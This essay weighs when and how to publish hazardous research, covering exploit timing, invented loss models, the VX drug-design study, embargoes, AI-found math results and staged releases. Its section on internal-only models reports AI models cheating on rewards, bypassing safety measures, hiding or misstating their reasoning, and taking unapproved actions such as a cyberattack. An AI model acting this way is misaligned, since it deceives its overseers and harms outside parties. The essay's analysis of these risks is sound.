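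Two of CrowdStrike's cases show how this happens. React2Shell was a flaw in widely used web software. Researchers told the maintainers privately, and the flaw became public on 3 December 2025, when patches came out. Within 24 hours, several working exploits were circulating and two groups linked to China were using the flaw. Over the first four days, CrowdStrike investigated more than 800 signs of suspected attacks at more than 80 victims. The private warning had given the maintainers time to write a patch, but attacks began before their users had time to install it.

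On 29 April 2026 a researcher published the technical details of CopyFail, a flaw in the Linux operating system, along with a working exploit. Linux's core developers had fixed the flaw, but several major versions of the system, including Ubuntu, had not yet adopted the fix. Just over 20 hours after publication, CrowdStrike caught a group linked to Belarus using the exploit against a Ukrainian government body. The group had changed the formatting of the public code, probably to evade detection, but not what it did. The paper and its code had supplied nearly everything the attackers needed. But CrowdStrike classified about 94% of the first day's activity as testing, so most of the people who ran the code were probably not attacking anyone. A count of downloads or uses would therefore have greatly overstated the harm.

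Attackers often don't need a publication. The security firm Mandiant, which Google owns, measures the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the figure as 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024. For 2025, Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates minus seven days, meaning that the first attack came, on average, a week before the patch. When a flaw is attacked before its patch is released, the first attackers learn nothing new from publication, and it may be how the victims find out. But publication also gives everyone else the method, as happened with CopyFail.

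CrowdStrike notes that attacks were speeding up before the most capable AI models arrived, and expects AI to shorten the delay further. There seems to be no comparable count of attacks that use AI research papers. Papers usually take more work to use than exploits do. The Brown students needed months to replicate GPT-2, and outsiders took two months to reproduce Google's unpublished quantum design. A reviewer might therefore expect misuse within hours if a release contains a finished tool and within months if it contains only an insight, and might expect those months to shrink as AI models get better at implementing papers.

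### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a team has found a weakness in a common system, and estimates the damage over the next year as follows:

expected loss = attackers who have the method × loss per attacker × share of targets unrepaired

Each attacker would cause $1 million of damage if no owners repaired their systems. Even if the team withholds the result, 10 attackers have the method. Publishing raises that number to 40, but also leads more owners to repair their systems. The lower rows of the table cover a similar weakness that is hard to repair.

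| Weakness | Choice | Attackers | Unrepaired | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairable | Withhold | 10 | 80% | $8m |
| Repairable | Publish at once | 40 | 30% | $12m |
| Repairable | Notify defenders, then publish | 40 | 15% | $6m |
| Hard to repair | Withhold | 10 | 90% | $9m |
| Hard to repair | Publish | 40 | 85% | $34m |

Publication multiplies the number of attackers by four, so it reduces the loss only if it cuts the share of targets left unrepaired to less than a quarter of what it would otherwise be. For the repairable weakness, that means below 20%. Publishing at once leaves 30% of targets unrepaired, which is too many, but notifying defenders first leaves 15%. If the early notice were less effective and left 25% unrepaired, the loss would be $10 million and the team should not publish.

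For the weakness that is hard to repair, publication would have to reduce the unrepaired share to 22.5%, but it reduces it only to 85%. Even if publication created only one new attacker, making eleven, the loss would be $9.35 million, still more than the $9 million from withholding.

The ranking also depends on how many attackers already have the method. If 16 had it instead of ten, withholding the repairable weakness would cost $12.8 million, and publishing at once would be better. The number of attackers who have the method is the hardest figure to find out, because attackers don't announce what they know. It also grows as more people find the result independently, which affects how long a team can usefully wait.

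The loss per attacker doesn't affect the ranking if it is the same for everyone, because it multiplies every row equally. But the new attackers may be less skilled. If each of the 30 caused only $300,000 of damage, publishing at once would cost (10 × $1m + 30 × $0.3m) × 0.3, or $5.7 million, which is less than withholding would cost. A reviewer who counts attackers without estimating how much damage each could do may therefore be much too cautious.

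The calculation also treats the unrepaired share as constant, but attackers can arrive within two days, while repairs take weeks. If half the attacks came while 80% of targets were unrepaired, and half after that share had fallen to 30%, the average would be 55%, and publishing at once would cost $22 million instead of $12 million. For software, CrowdStrike's and Verizon's figures suggest that this kind of error is quite likely.

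Finally, the sum leaves out scientific benefit. Shevlane and Dafoe also restrict their framework to security, and warn against using it alone to set publication policy. They note that publication can have other benefits, such as economic growth, better lives, further science, international ties among scientists and civilian oversight of research. If these were worth more than $4 million in the example, publishing the repairable weakness at once would be better than withholding it, although notifying defenders first would probably still be best. For the weakness that is hard to repair, they would have to be worth more than $25 million.

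### The drug-design study

Real cases seldom come with such numbers. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues published a short study of how someone might misuse drug-design software. A Swiss government conference on threats from new chemistry and biology had invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to speak about possible misuse of its AI, a question the company had never considered. Its software normally avoids toxic molecules, and the researchers had it look for them instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules predicted to be more toxic than publicly known agents.

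The researchers disclosed that this was possible, how long it took and, in general terms, how they had done it. They withheld the details of their method, though the journal's reviewers could ask to see them, and they never released the molecules. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins reports that Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute behind the conference, approved the manuscript before submission, and that the journal's editor and reviewers then removed details the researchers had thought safe to include.

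Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive and a co-author, explained the decision to publish in the blog post *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* He wrote that the software, data and hardware for such work had become widely available, and that the authors wanted to warn people of this. They struggled to include enough detail to avoid being vague. They did not investigate whether anyone could make the new molecules, and did not make or test any. They considered the reappearance of VX sufficient validation and a reason to stop. After publication, some people emailed to ask for the molecules, and the company refused.

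The study probably wouldn't have helped a poisoner much, because a would-be poisoner mostly lacks the ability to make and use a weapon, and a list of predicted molecules doesn't supply it. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, point out that traditional chemical weapons remain easier to use than new ones would be. One of them also co-wrote the drug-design study, so this isn't a hostile critic's view. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objected more bluntly that the world already has enough chemical weapons without AI. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, says in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that past weapons programmes repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory failed in practice.

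The study did, however, publicise the idea that someone could easily redirect a drug-design program. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher, told Scientific American that the speed of such software could still help someone develop a weapon. This is a reasonable concern about the software in general but a weaker objection to the paper, because a chemist skilled enough to act on the idea could probably have thought of it.

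Defenders had no patch to install, and the study exposed no legal gap, because the Chemical Weapons Convention already covers any toxic chemical used as a weapon, including new ones. The study could mainly serve as an alert. The company's own history suggests that an alert was useful, since its researchers had worked on computer models of toxicity for years without thinking about misuse, and others in their field may not have either. The authors briefed the White House science office and proposed controls on access to such software. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation premature until somebody showed that the technology could readily lead to a weapon, but showing that would have required the further work that the authors thought was wrong to do.

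In his later slides, Ekins lists many invitations from governments, universities and arms-control bodies, but also asks whether the paper should have been published. The invitations show that people paid attention, but not that the risk fell. On balance, publishing in this form looks right, since the details that might have helped an attacker stayed private and the warning did not depend on them. But this is a judgement, as nobody has measured the harm or the benefit.

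### Rare and very large harms

Reviewers can check an estimate about website break-ins against thousands of past cases, but they have almost none for a mass poisoning or an engineered pandemic. A clean record is also less reassuring than it seems. Suppose scientists had published 1,000 comparable papers and no catastrophe had followed. By a standard statistical rule, the chance of catastrophe per paper could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. If a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, the expected loss per paper could be anything from almost nothing to about $30 million. This range also assumes that the next paper resembles the previous thousand, and reviewers worry most about papers that differ from earlier ones.

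Reviewers must therefore rely on judgement, and experts' judgements differ. EBRC (2022), a consortium of engineering biologists, calls weighing the risks and benefits of publishing work such as building viruses from scratch "difficult and often subjective". Reviewers disagreed over Microsoft's DNA-screening work, for example, and according to the National Academies, James Diggans of Twist said their opinions varied with how they perceived the risk. Two laboratories could reach opposite decisions about the same paper because they asked different people.

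Hanke and colleagues add that risks are hard to estimate in practice because few people know enough about AI, biosecurity and national security at once, and intelligence about attackers' aims is often classified. Developers may also play down risks to avoid delay. Estimates of benefit are no more reliable, because frameworks for laboratory biology concentrate on risk and tend to assume that reducing it maximises benefit. A score that combines risk and benefit can look far more precise than it is.

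Experts can also overestimate danger. Brackmann and colleagues recall early fears that 3D printing would let people evade export controls by making equipment for chemical or biological weapons themselves. By 2022 the technology had not developed as feared. Such examples don't show that large risks are generally exaggerated, because fears that eventually come true can also seem mistaken until then.

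Even with a poor estimate of the risk, a reviewer can calculate how large the risk would have to be to outweigh the benefit of publishing. If publishing a paper is worth $5 million and the catastrophe would cost $10 billion, publication is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of catastrophe by less than 1 in 2,000. Experts who cannot agree on the exact probability may still agree on whether it is above or below that threshold. If they don't, the reviewer at least knows that the decision depends on an unknown probability, and can look for a form of release that makes the decision less sensitive to it.

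Hanke and colleagues suggest having at least two people review each case independently, using shared criteria with worked examples, and keeping an anonymised register of decisions. Organisations could use the register to measure how often reviewers disagree about the same case, but not to check whether the reviewers were right about a catastrophe that has never happened.

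## Deciding whether to wait, and for how long

A reviewer who can't tell whether a paper would do more harm than good can recommend publishing it later. The group may then set an embargo, a fixed period during which nobody may publish the finished result, or it may wait until it feels more certain.

The case for waiting depends on four things all being true to some degree: nobody can take a publication back, people understand a new result poorly at first, time brings knowledge or repairs, and no one else will release the same thing in the meantime. A group gains nothing by waiting if it learns and repairs nothing, or if a rival publishes next week.

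### Nobody can take a publication back

A group that waits can still publish later, but it can't withdraw what it has published. Wasil and colleagues think this asymmetry should count when the consequences are deeply uncertain.

Irreversibility is a reason to wait only if the group can find out more in the meantime, and how strong a reason depends on what the group will learn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a result is equally likely to bring $10 million of benefit or $8 million of harm. Publishing it today is worth $1 million on average. If waiting three months would reveal which it is but reduce the benefit by $1 million, the group could publish only in the good case and expect 0.5 × $9 million, or $4.5 million. If the wait revealed nothing, the group could expect only $0.5 million from publishing, because the possible benefit would be smaller and the risk of harm the same.

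The main objection to waiting is that delay can also cause irreversible harm. If an attacker already has the method and uses it to steal data during the embargo, publishing the paper later won't undo the theft. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a broader version of this objection in October 2026, when academics were complaining about the pace of the company's scientific releases. According to TechRadar's *Sam Altman defends OpenAI’s science blitz*, he said that humanity deserves fundamental knowledge and that "we should not be sitting on a major fundamental science discovery". Prompt release is a good default for a theorem that helps no attacker, but it can't be a rule for every discovery. OpenAI doesn't treat it as one, since it has told staff to stay away from mathematics that might break encryption.

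### What a group can learn by waiting

A delay of weeks can settle a specific question and change what a company releases. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 1 September OpenAI had found that Astra reached the "critical" threshold, and it said it would soon release the model broadly but at first give its strongest hacking abilities only to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

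Even for a model, though, testing can't remove every doubt, so a company that waited for certainty would never release anything. OpenAI halted the roll-out of another model in late September over doubts about whether it stayed within what users had authorised and accurately reported what it had done. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but said that tests can't show everything a model might do in a new situation. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may leave the cause in place. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, added that testing AI agents one at a time doesn't always predict how a group of them will behave.

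Papers are harder still to assess, because they have no behaviour to test. The authors can ask specialists what an attacker could do with a paper, or pay for a laboratory experiment like the one that found Microsoft's redesigned proteins to be mostly inactive. After that, they learn little by holding the paper back, and outsiders often learn more from the published version. Google found out about the flaws in its quantum proof because Trail of Bits could read the code. Uncertainty about a paper's effects therefore justifies a delay only if somebody is going to study them, and a review should record who will do it, what question they are trying to answer and when they expect to finish. If the group can't provide those details, more waiting probably won't help it decide.

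### Time for repairs

The reason to delay is more concrete when a paper reveals a weakness in a working system, because someone can fix the system before attackers learn of the problem. The benefit of the delay depends on how long the repair takes and how soon an attacker finds the weakness independently.

The following model is invented. A laboratory finds a weakness in a widely used system and privately tells the people who can repair it. They work at a steady pace and finish in 12 months. Meanwhile an attacker may find the same weakness, with the same chance in every month, and on average this takes six months. The laboratory plans to publish after d months, so attackers get the result at publication or at rediscovery, whichever comes first. The expected share of systems still unprotected at that moment is

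1 − (6/12)(1 − e^(−d/6))

The term 6(1 − e^(−d/6)) is the average number of months before attackers get the result, and each of those months protects another twelfth of the systems. The table also covers faster and slower rediscovery.

| Delay before publication | Rediscovery takes 2 months on average | 6 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 months | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
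| 6 months | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 12 months | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.21 |

If rediscovery takes six months on average, the first month of delay lowers the unprotected share by nearly eight percentage points, and the twelfth month lowers it by only about one. By then there is an 86% chance that an attacker has already found the weakness, in which case further secrecy protects nobody. Waiting more than a year achieves nothing, because the repairs are complete. If rediscovery takes only two months on average, a year's delay achieves little, and more than three-quarters of the benefit comes in the first three months. If it takes two years, a full year's embargo is well worthwhile.

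This assumes that somebody is fixing the flaw. If nobody is, the share stays at 1.00 for any delay, and a six-month embargo only postpones the harm, by 3.8 months on average. That may be worth something if a defence could turn up in the meantime, but a laboratory that hasn't told anyone who could fix the flaw shouldn't describe the delay as protection. Telling them carries a risk too, since each person who knows might leak the secret, and a leak works like faster rediscovery.

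The model leaves out one advantage of publishing, that it may prompt owners who had never heard of the problem to fix it quickly. Suppose repairs go twice as fast once the weakness is public. We can then measure exposure over time by adding up the share of systems unprotected in each month that attackers have the method. Publishing at once gives the equivalent of 3.0 months with every system exposed. A three-month delay reduces this to 2.2 and a six-month delay to about 2.3, but a twelve-month delay brings it back up to 2.6, because an attacker who finds the weakness early can use it unnoticed while owners are still making repairs slowly.

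In this version, the best time to publish is after 4.2 months, when the chance that an attacker already has the method reaches one half. If publicity made repairs three times as fast, the laboratory should publish after 2.4 months, when that chance reaches one third. In general, if publicity makes repairs k times as fast, the laboratory should publish when the chance reaches 1/k. But real attackers don't spread their work out evenly. Where most of the damage comes in the first two days, as CrowdStrike's figures suggest it can, the share unprotected on the day of publication matters more than the total, so the table is the better guide.

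### Whether somebody else will find it first

The time to rediscovery is the hardest number in the model to estimate, and AI has probably made it much shorter. The best public example comes from mathematics. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The solver gets a list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches, and must find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies them all. With n switches there are 2^n settings, so each extra switch doubles the number. The hypothesis was that the time any algorithm needs to solve the puzzle must also grow exponentially, and more than 800 papers came to assume this or something stronger.

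On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and Anthropic followed with its own. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal model discovered the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and describes OpenAI's result as independent and concurrent. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) puts OpenAI's discovery on the same day. It gives no source for that date, but it cites a report in *Science* that a team spent ten days rewriting OpenAI's unreadable first version, which is consistent with a discovery on 16 October. Two laboratories therefore refuted a hypothesis that had stood for 27 years within days of each other.

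If results like this took another six months on average to rediscover, a second finder would turn up within ten days only about 5% of the time. There were other such cases that year. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that dates from the late 1970s, and OpenAI released one later the same day. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) thought the techniques looked similar. Hall, in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*, reported that in July a doctoral student at MIT and a pair of cryptographers at the University of California had each used the same OpenAI model, in different ways, to prove the same result.

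These cases can't be used to estimate how often laboratories independently find the same thing, because people notice and report coincidences. OpenAI's models have helped to prove hundreds of results, and when only one laboratory finds something, that fact doesn't make news. Both companies also work on famous open problems, whereas nobody else may be looking for a flaw in one bank's software. Release dates are even weaker evidence than discovery dates, since a company with a finished proof may rush to release it after seeing a rival's.

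The discoveries are also not always as independent as they look. In September OpenAI announced the solution of another major mathematical problem. Altman admitted that the company had begun the effort after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved one, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). "We were curious if ours could do it too," he said, adding that the two approaches appeared to be different. This is an example of Bostrom's attention hazard, because word that a solution existed was enough to start a search, even without a leak of the proof. An embargo that keeps a method secret but not its existence may therefore be much weaker than the group believes.

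The model's assumption that rediscovery is equally likely in every month also looks wrong. Nobody refuted the hypothesis for 27 years, and then two AI systems did it at almost the same time, presumably because both had just become good enough. If an AI model found the result, a reviewer should ask which other models could find it and when people outside the laboratory will have access to one of them. The group can partly test this by giving the problem to publicly available models, with no hint of the answer, and seeing how often they succeed. If they often do, the embargo protects very little. Repeated failure is weaker evidence, because somebody else may search harder or prompt more cleverly.

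The refutation is a good test of the fourth premise, but it isn't evidence about harm, because the algorithm is useless in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the choices in OpenAI's paper that its best algorithm amounts to trying every setting unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such an input. OpenAI's paper doesn't give this figure, so here too an outsider learned something about the result's effects by reading the paper after publication.

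A harmless first version can improve quickly, though. Within two days of the announcement, two outside researchers had posted versions intended to be simple, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) described an even simpler refutation. These versions made the idea easier to understand but did not make the algorithm faster. If a result were dangerous, the same kind of work could let less skilled readers use it.

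A second finder matters most if it publishes the result or uses it to attack. A careful one may also stay silent, in which case the first laboratory loses nothing by waiting. But the laboratory can't count on that, because companies judge the same risks differently. In the same month that OpenAI slowed Astra, Anthropic said its own most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards it had set out. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute in which Anthropic had refused on safety grounds, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. The case shows that one company's refusal may not keep something off the market for even a day, though it probably overstates how fast a rival would publish a paper, which has no customer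 waiting for it.

For these reasons, an embargo needs conditions for ending it as well as an end date. If attacks begin or someone else publishes, the laboratory should normally release at least the information that defenders need. If repairs are late, extending the embargo may be justified, but the laboratory should first reassess how likely it is that attackers already have the result. The release of a much stronger public model is also a reason to reconsider the embargo, because thousands of people can then use it to search for the same result.

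### Research that speeds up AI

People who withhold a method that makes AI systems more capable hope to slow AI progress in general, or the progress of particular rivals, so that safety research has more time. Unlike with a software flaw, there is no repair to wait for, and the argument for delay has different weak points.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) considers openness about code, science, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, among other things. Bostrom thought more openness would mostly do good in the short term, but he worried about the period when someone is about to build very advanced AI. If developers have shared their science and code, several may be about equally close to building it, and one that spends time on safety, or accepts a safety measure that limits performance, may lose to one that doesn't. He favoured openness about safety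 techniques and goals more, because it seemed to him beneficial in both the short and the long term.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that it published most of its AI research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published capabilities work because it wanted to avoid speeding up AI progress.

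Wasil and colleagues illustrate how the race might work with a scenario in which twenty major laboratories are all within three months of the leader. The least careful laboratory has a real chance of winning, and the careful ones know this, so they feel pressure to cut their own safety work. If there were fewer competitors and they were further apart, the leader could take longer. They suggest that DeepMind's scaling-laws paper on Chinchilla, a language model, may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful models.

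Delaying a single paper probably makes little difference. Wasil and colleagues, responding to the complaint that secrecy would delay the benefits of AI, expect publication policies to have only a small effect on when very advanced AI arrives. If they are right, these policies won't give safety researchers much extra time either. Bostrom's argument about the distance between competitors still applies, because it doesn't require the whole field to slow down.

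Suppose a method would make a rival's research 10% faster, and the rival would find it without help in six months. Withholding it would set the rival back by 0.6 months, or about 18 days. Almost any scientific benefit could outweigh that, so a board that reviewed papers one at a time would nearly always publish. But a laboratory that withheld twenty such methods would set the rival back by a year, if the effects simply added up. It therefore makes more sense to set a policy for a whole class of work that could speed up a rival than to decide paper by paper. The case for withholding, whether one paper or a whole class, is weaker if the rival would find the methods sooner. If it needed only one month, withholding all twenty would set it back by two months.

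The argument also depends on who is in the lead. Wasil and colleagues accept that concentrating knowledge in a few leading companies could be a mistake if those companies aren't responsible. Secrecy also keeps safety researchers elsewhere from examining the work, and they might have found flaws in it. Once the main competitors have a method, withholding it no longer slows them but still keeps university researchers from studying it. A laboratory that holds back capabilities work should therefore check periodically whether its rivals have caught up, and publish whatever those rivals already know.

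AI companies currently mix openness with secrecy. In the autumn of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic published a series of mathematical results from models that they had not released. Anthropic said in its statement on refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis that the model generated 14 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), but it did not say how it trained the model. Such announcements don't show competitors how to train a similar model, but they do show what is possible, which gives competitors a reason to try, as Altman's remark about the rumours suggests. Bostrom had listed openness about capabilities among the kinds of openness that might tighten a race, though he was less confident about it than about openness in science and code. A company that withholds its methods to slow the race should consider the effect of its announcements as part of the same decision.

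### Models that never leave the company

Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI now want more than a delay. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of both companies no longer believed that anyone could safely release their strongest internal models. The report draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that people at both companies have discussed keeping future models for internal use only and that some think the companies should stop training new ones.

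The sources worried mainly about control. Models learn by trial and error to earn rewards, and more capable ones get better at earning them by cheating, including by bypassing safety measures. Researchers used to watch for this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or misstate it. Several employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Because the sources are anonymous, the report is good evidence that some insiders hold these views, but not of how common the views are. Others told Axios they thought the control problems were fixable.

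Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. Reported incidents support this. According to Fortune (2026), models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing internally had already taken unapproved actions in the outside world, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff relied heavily on "Model 2", which the company had no plans to release, for coding, generating data and tasks carried out by AI agents.

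Withholding a model mainly prevents misuse by customers. The sources worried most about a model that deceives the people running it, and withholding protects much less against that, because those people are still running the model and may be giving it access to the company's code. Withholding does reduce the number of systems the model can reach, and it lets the company shut the model down without cutting off customers. But employees who think a model is out of control have a stronger case for restricting its use inside the company, or for not training its successor, than for only keeping it off the market.

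Outsiders also learn less about a model they can't use. When a company releases a model, independent researchers can look for flaws and find out where it becomes dangerous. With an internal model, they depend on what the company chooses to report. Anthropic disclosed that Model 2 existed and was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but outsiders can't check that description. Discussing OpenAI's halted release, Barez argued that such decisions need independent oversight and shouldn't rest on a company's voluntary process. That argument applies at least as strongly to a model that only its maker sees. Giving outside testers such as METR access would recover some of the lost knowledge without a public release, provided they may publish their findings.

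Keeping a model internal gives the owners of affected systems longer to make repairs, because few people can rediscover a weakness while only a few laboratories have a model that can find it. Releasing the model lets everyone search for it. Before a release, a company should therefore check whether the new model can reproduce the hazardous findings the company has under embargo, and make sure that the repairs are finished or that the people responsible for them know how little time is left.

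## Choosing how much to release, and to whom

A group that decides to release a hazardous result still has to choose how much to release and who should get it. Between publishing everything and publishing nothing, it can publish a result without its method, leave hazardous data out of a model, or release a model in stages. It can also embargo the work, warn the people who can repair a weakness before telling anyone else, or give sensitive material only to applicants it has checked. Groups often combine these measures. Microsoft kept its protein study secret while companies made repairs, then published the paper and restricted the data.

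### Full publication

Under full publication, anyone can get the paper, the code and the data, along with the weights if the work produced a model. Outside researchers lose no access, and defenders can see what they face. But nothing stops a reader who wants to misuse the result, so full publication fails when attackers can act on the details before defenders can, as happened with the CopyFail exploit.

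Google's quantum-computing team used to publish its complete designs for breaking RSA, a widely used form of encryption, so that others could check them. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) explained why the team had changed this practice in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*.

### A result without its method

The team had found a more efficient way for a quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, web traffic and electronic passports, among other things. It estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could do this in minutes. That is about a twentieth of the number estimated earlier. Nobody has built such a machine, but replacing the cryptography will take years, and people may put off starting if they think an attack needs a larger machine than it does.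 So the team published the estimate, but it withheld the circuit, the sequence of operations the computer would run, because an attacker might use it. Babbush and colleagues compare this to the embargoes that are normal in computer security, which usually last a few months but can run longer when a flaw is hard to fix.

An estimate without evidence would also have caused trouble, because cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence and even a false claim that someone could soon break them might do damage. Google therefore backed the estimate with a zero-knowledge proof.

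In an example from Trail of Bits, someone runs a program that adds two secret numbers and prints 5. The proof shows everyone else that the program really ran and printed 5, but not whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In Google's case, the secret was the part of the circuit that uses most of the computing resources. The program tested it on about 9,000 random inputs and checked that it stayed within a stated size. The program generated the inputs from the circuit itself, so Google could not pick easy ones. A circuit that gave wrong answers on even 1% of inputs would have had practically no chance of passing. The proof revealed two general features of the design, but earlier published designs had them too.

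Google Research urged other teams to follow its example, but Gidney (2026), who helped design the circuit, now advises against it. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, he recalls that he had meant to publish the design in the usual way, but some people objected and the proof was a compromise. When André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria matched the hidden circuit two months later, he worked from the Google team's earlier papers. One of them, on a different quantum algorithm, had explained a more efficient way to multiply, and the computation for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography also consists mainly of multiplication. To protect the circuit, Google would have had to keep the multiplication technique secret as well. Before researchers withhold a method, they should check how much of it they have already published.

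Gidney also argues that announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, besides confirming that a solution exists. In a field as small as quantum computing, the announcement could multiply the number of people working on the problem by a hundred. A ruthless attacker would also learn whom to threaten. He concludes, "We should just publish openly."

This is one case, and one unfavourable to withholding, since the method was nearly public already. Still, the timing suggests that publishing the estimate helped and withholding the circuit did little. The estimate gave defenders what they needed for planning, with or without the circuit. Withholding the circuit gained two months, during which no attacker had a computer to run it on, while Google's own target for replacing its vulnerable cryptography is 2029. Publishing a result without its method makes more sense when the repair will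 probably be finished before anyone rebuilds the method.

Outside researchers can't improve a method without seeing it. They also have to trust the software that checks the proof, and Trail of Bits showed, by forging a proof, that this software can have bugs.

An easier way to do the same thing is to publish a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can work back from a good hash to the text, but once the text is public, anyone can check that the two match. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic published hashes of its reports on many unrepaired software flaws and promised to release the details after a fix. Each hash works like Hooke's anagram. It proves that Anthropic had a particular document on a particular date, but not that the flaw described in it is real.

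### Leaving out data

Developers of biological models can leave hazardous material out of the training data and then release the model. Evo 2, for example, was trained on the genomes of many kinds of organism, but its developers excluded some viral sequences. The exclusion is meant to make the public model poor at tasks involving those viruses while keeping it useful for most of biology. It also makes the model less useful to scientists who study the same viruses to make vaccines.

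The exclusion works against someone who uses the model as supplied, but much less well against someone who can fine-tune it, meaning train it further on new data. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that users of the first Evo model have already bypassed the safeguard by adding harmful viral data back through fine-tuning. That evidence concerns the earlier model, but there is no obvious reason why Evo 2 would be immune if users can fine-tune it too.

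The exclusion gives more protection when the missing data is harder to get. If the data is in a public database, excluding it mainly adds work, and a reviewer should estimate how much skill and computing power that takes. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares two recent proposals, one to govern access to sensitive biological data and the other to govern access to the tools. The proposals probably work better together, because restricting the data makes the exclusion harder to undo.

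### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer publishes a weaker version first and watches how people use it before releasing a stronger one. The best-known example is GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to generate convincing misinformation, so it released only a small version with 124 million parameters (the values a model learns in training). The full model had about 1.5 billion.

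OpenAI at first withheld the full model without announcing a series of stages. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI switched to a "staged release" in May, when it published a version with 355 million parameters. It published a version with 774 million in August, then said it planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the August version changed its mind. It released the full model in November.

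Between stages, outside partners studied the models. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so the text from the full model was only slightly more credible than that from the 774-million version. OpenAI also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but it could have missed some because people could run the released models on their own computers, where OpenAI couldn't monitor them.

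Meanwhile, outsiders were building their own copies of GPT-2. Connor Leahy, who later became Conjecture's infohazard coordinator, announced in June 2019 that he had made one and would release it, then decided not to after talking to OpenAI and others. The two Brown University students released theirs in August, within days of OpenAI's 774-million-parameter version. By November other organisations had published larger models. OpenAI continued with its plan anyway, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

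The staged release was an inconclusive test of whether withholding the full model prevented harm, because by the last stage people who wanted a similar model could get one elsewhere. But the delay gave the partners time to measure the smaller models, and OpenAI had said in advance what might make it stop the release.

In 2019, critics called OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 a publicity stunt, while others thought it a smart precaution. The decision did bring OpenAI publicity, but that doesn't establish its motive. A developer releasing a model in stages can partly answer the charge by publishing, before the first stage, what it will measure and which findings would stop the next stage. OpenAI did some of this, but only halfway through the release.

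Researchers outside the partnerships waited nine months for the full model, and results from a small model may not hold for a large one. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't return to an earlier stage if something goes wrong.

### Embargo and coordinated disclosure

An embargo delays access for everyone equally. Google DeepMind, for instance, reportedly holds back some papers on generative AI for six months. During that time, outside researchers may repeat work that is already finished, and a rival may publish first anyway.

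Coordinated disclosure means telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling the public, so that they have time to repair it. The laboratories whose models found weaknesses in HAWK, a digital-signature scheme, and in lattice-based cryptography in 2026 had to decide whom to tell before the public. For ordinary software, Anthropic follows the common convention of publishing a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. The wait sets outside researchers back a few months, which is a small loss compared with indefinite secrecy.

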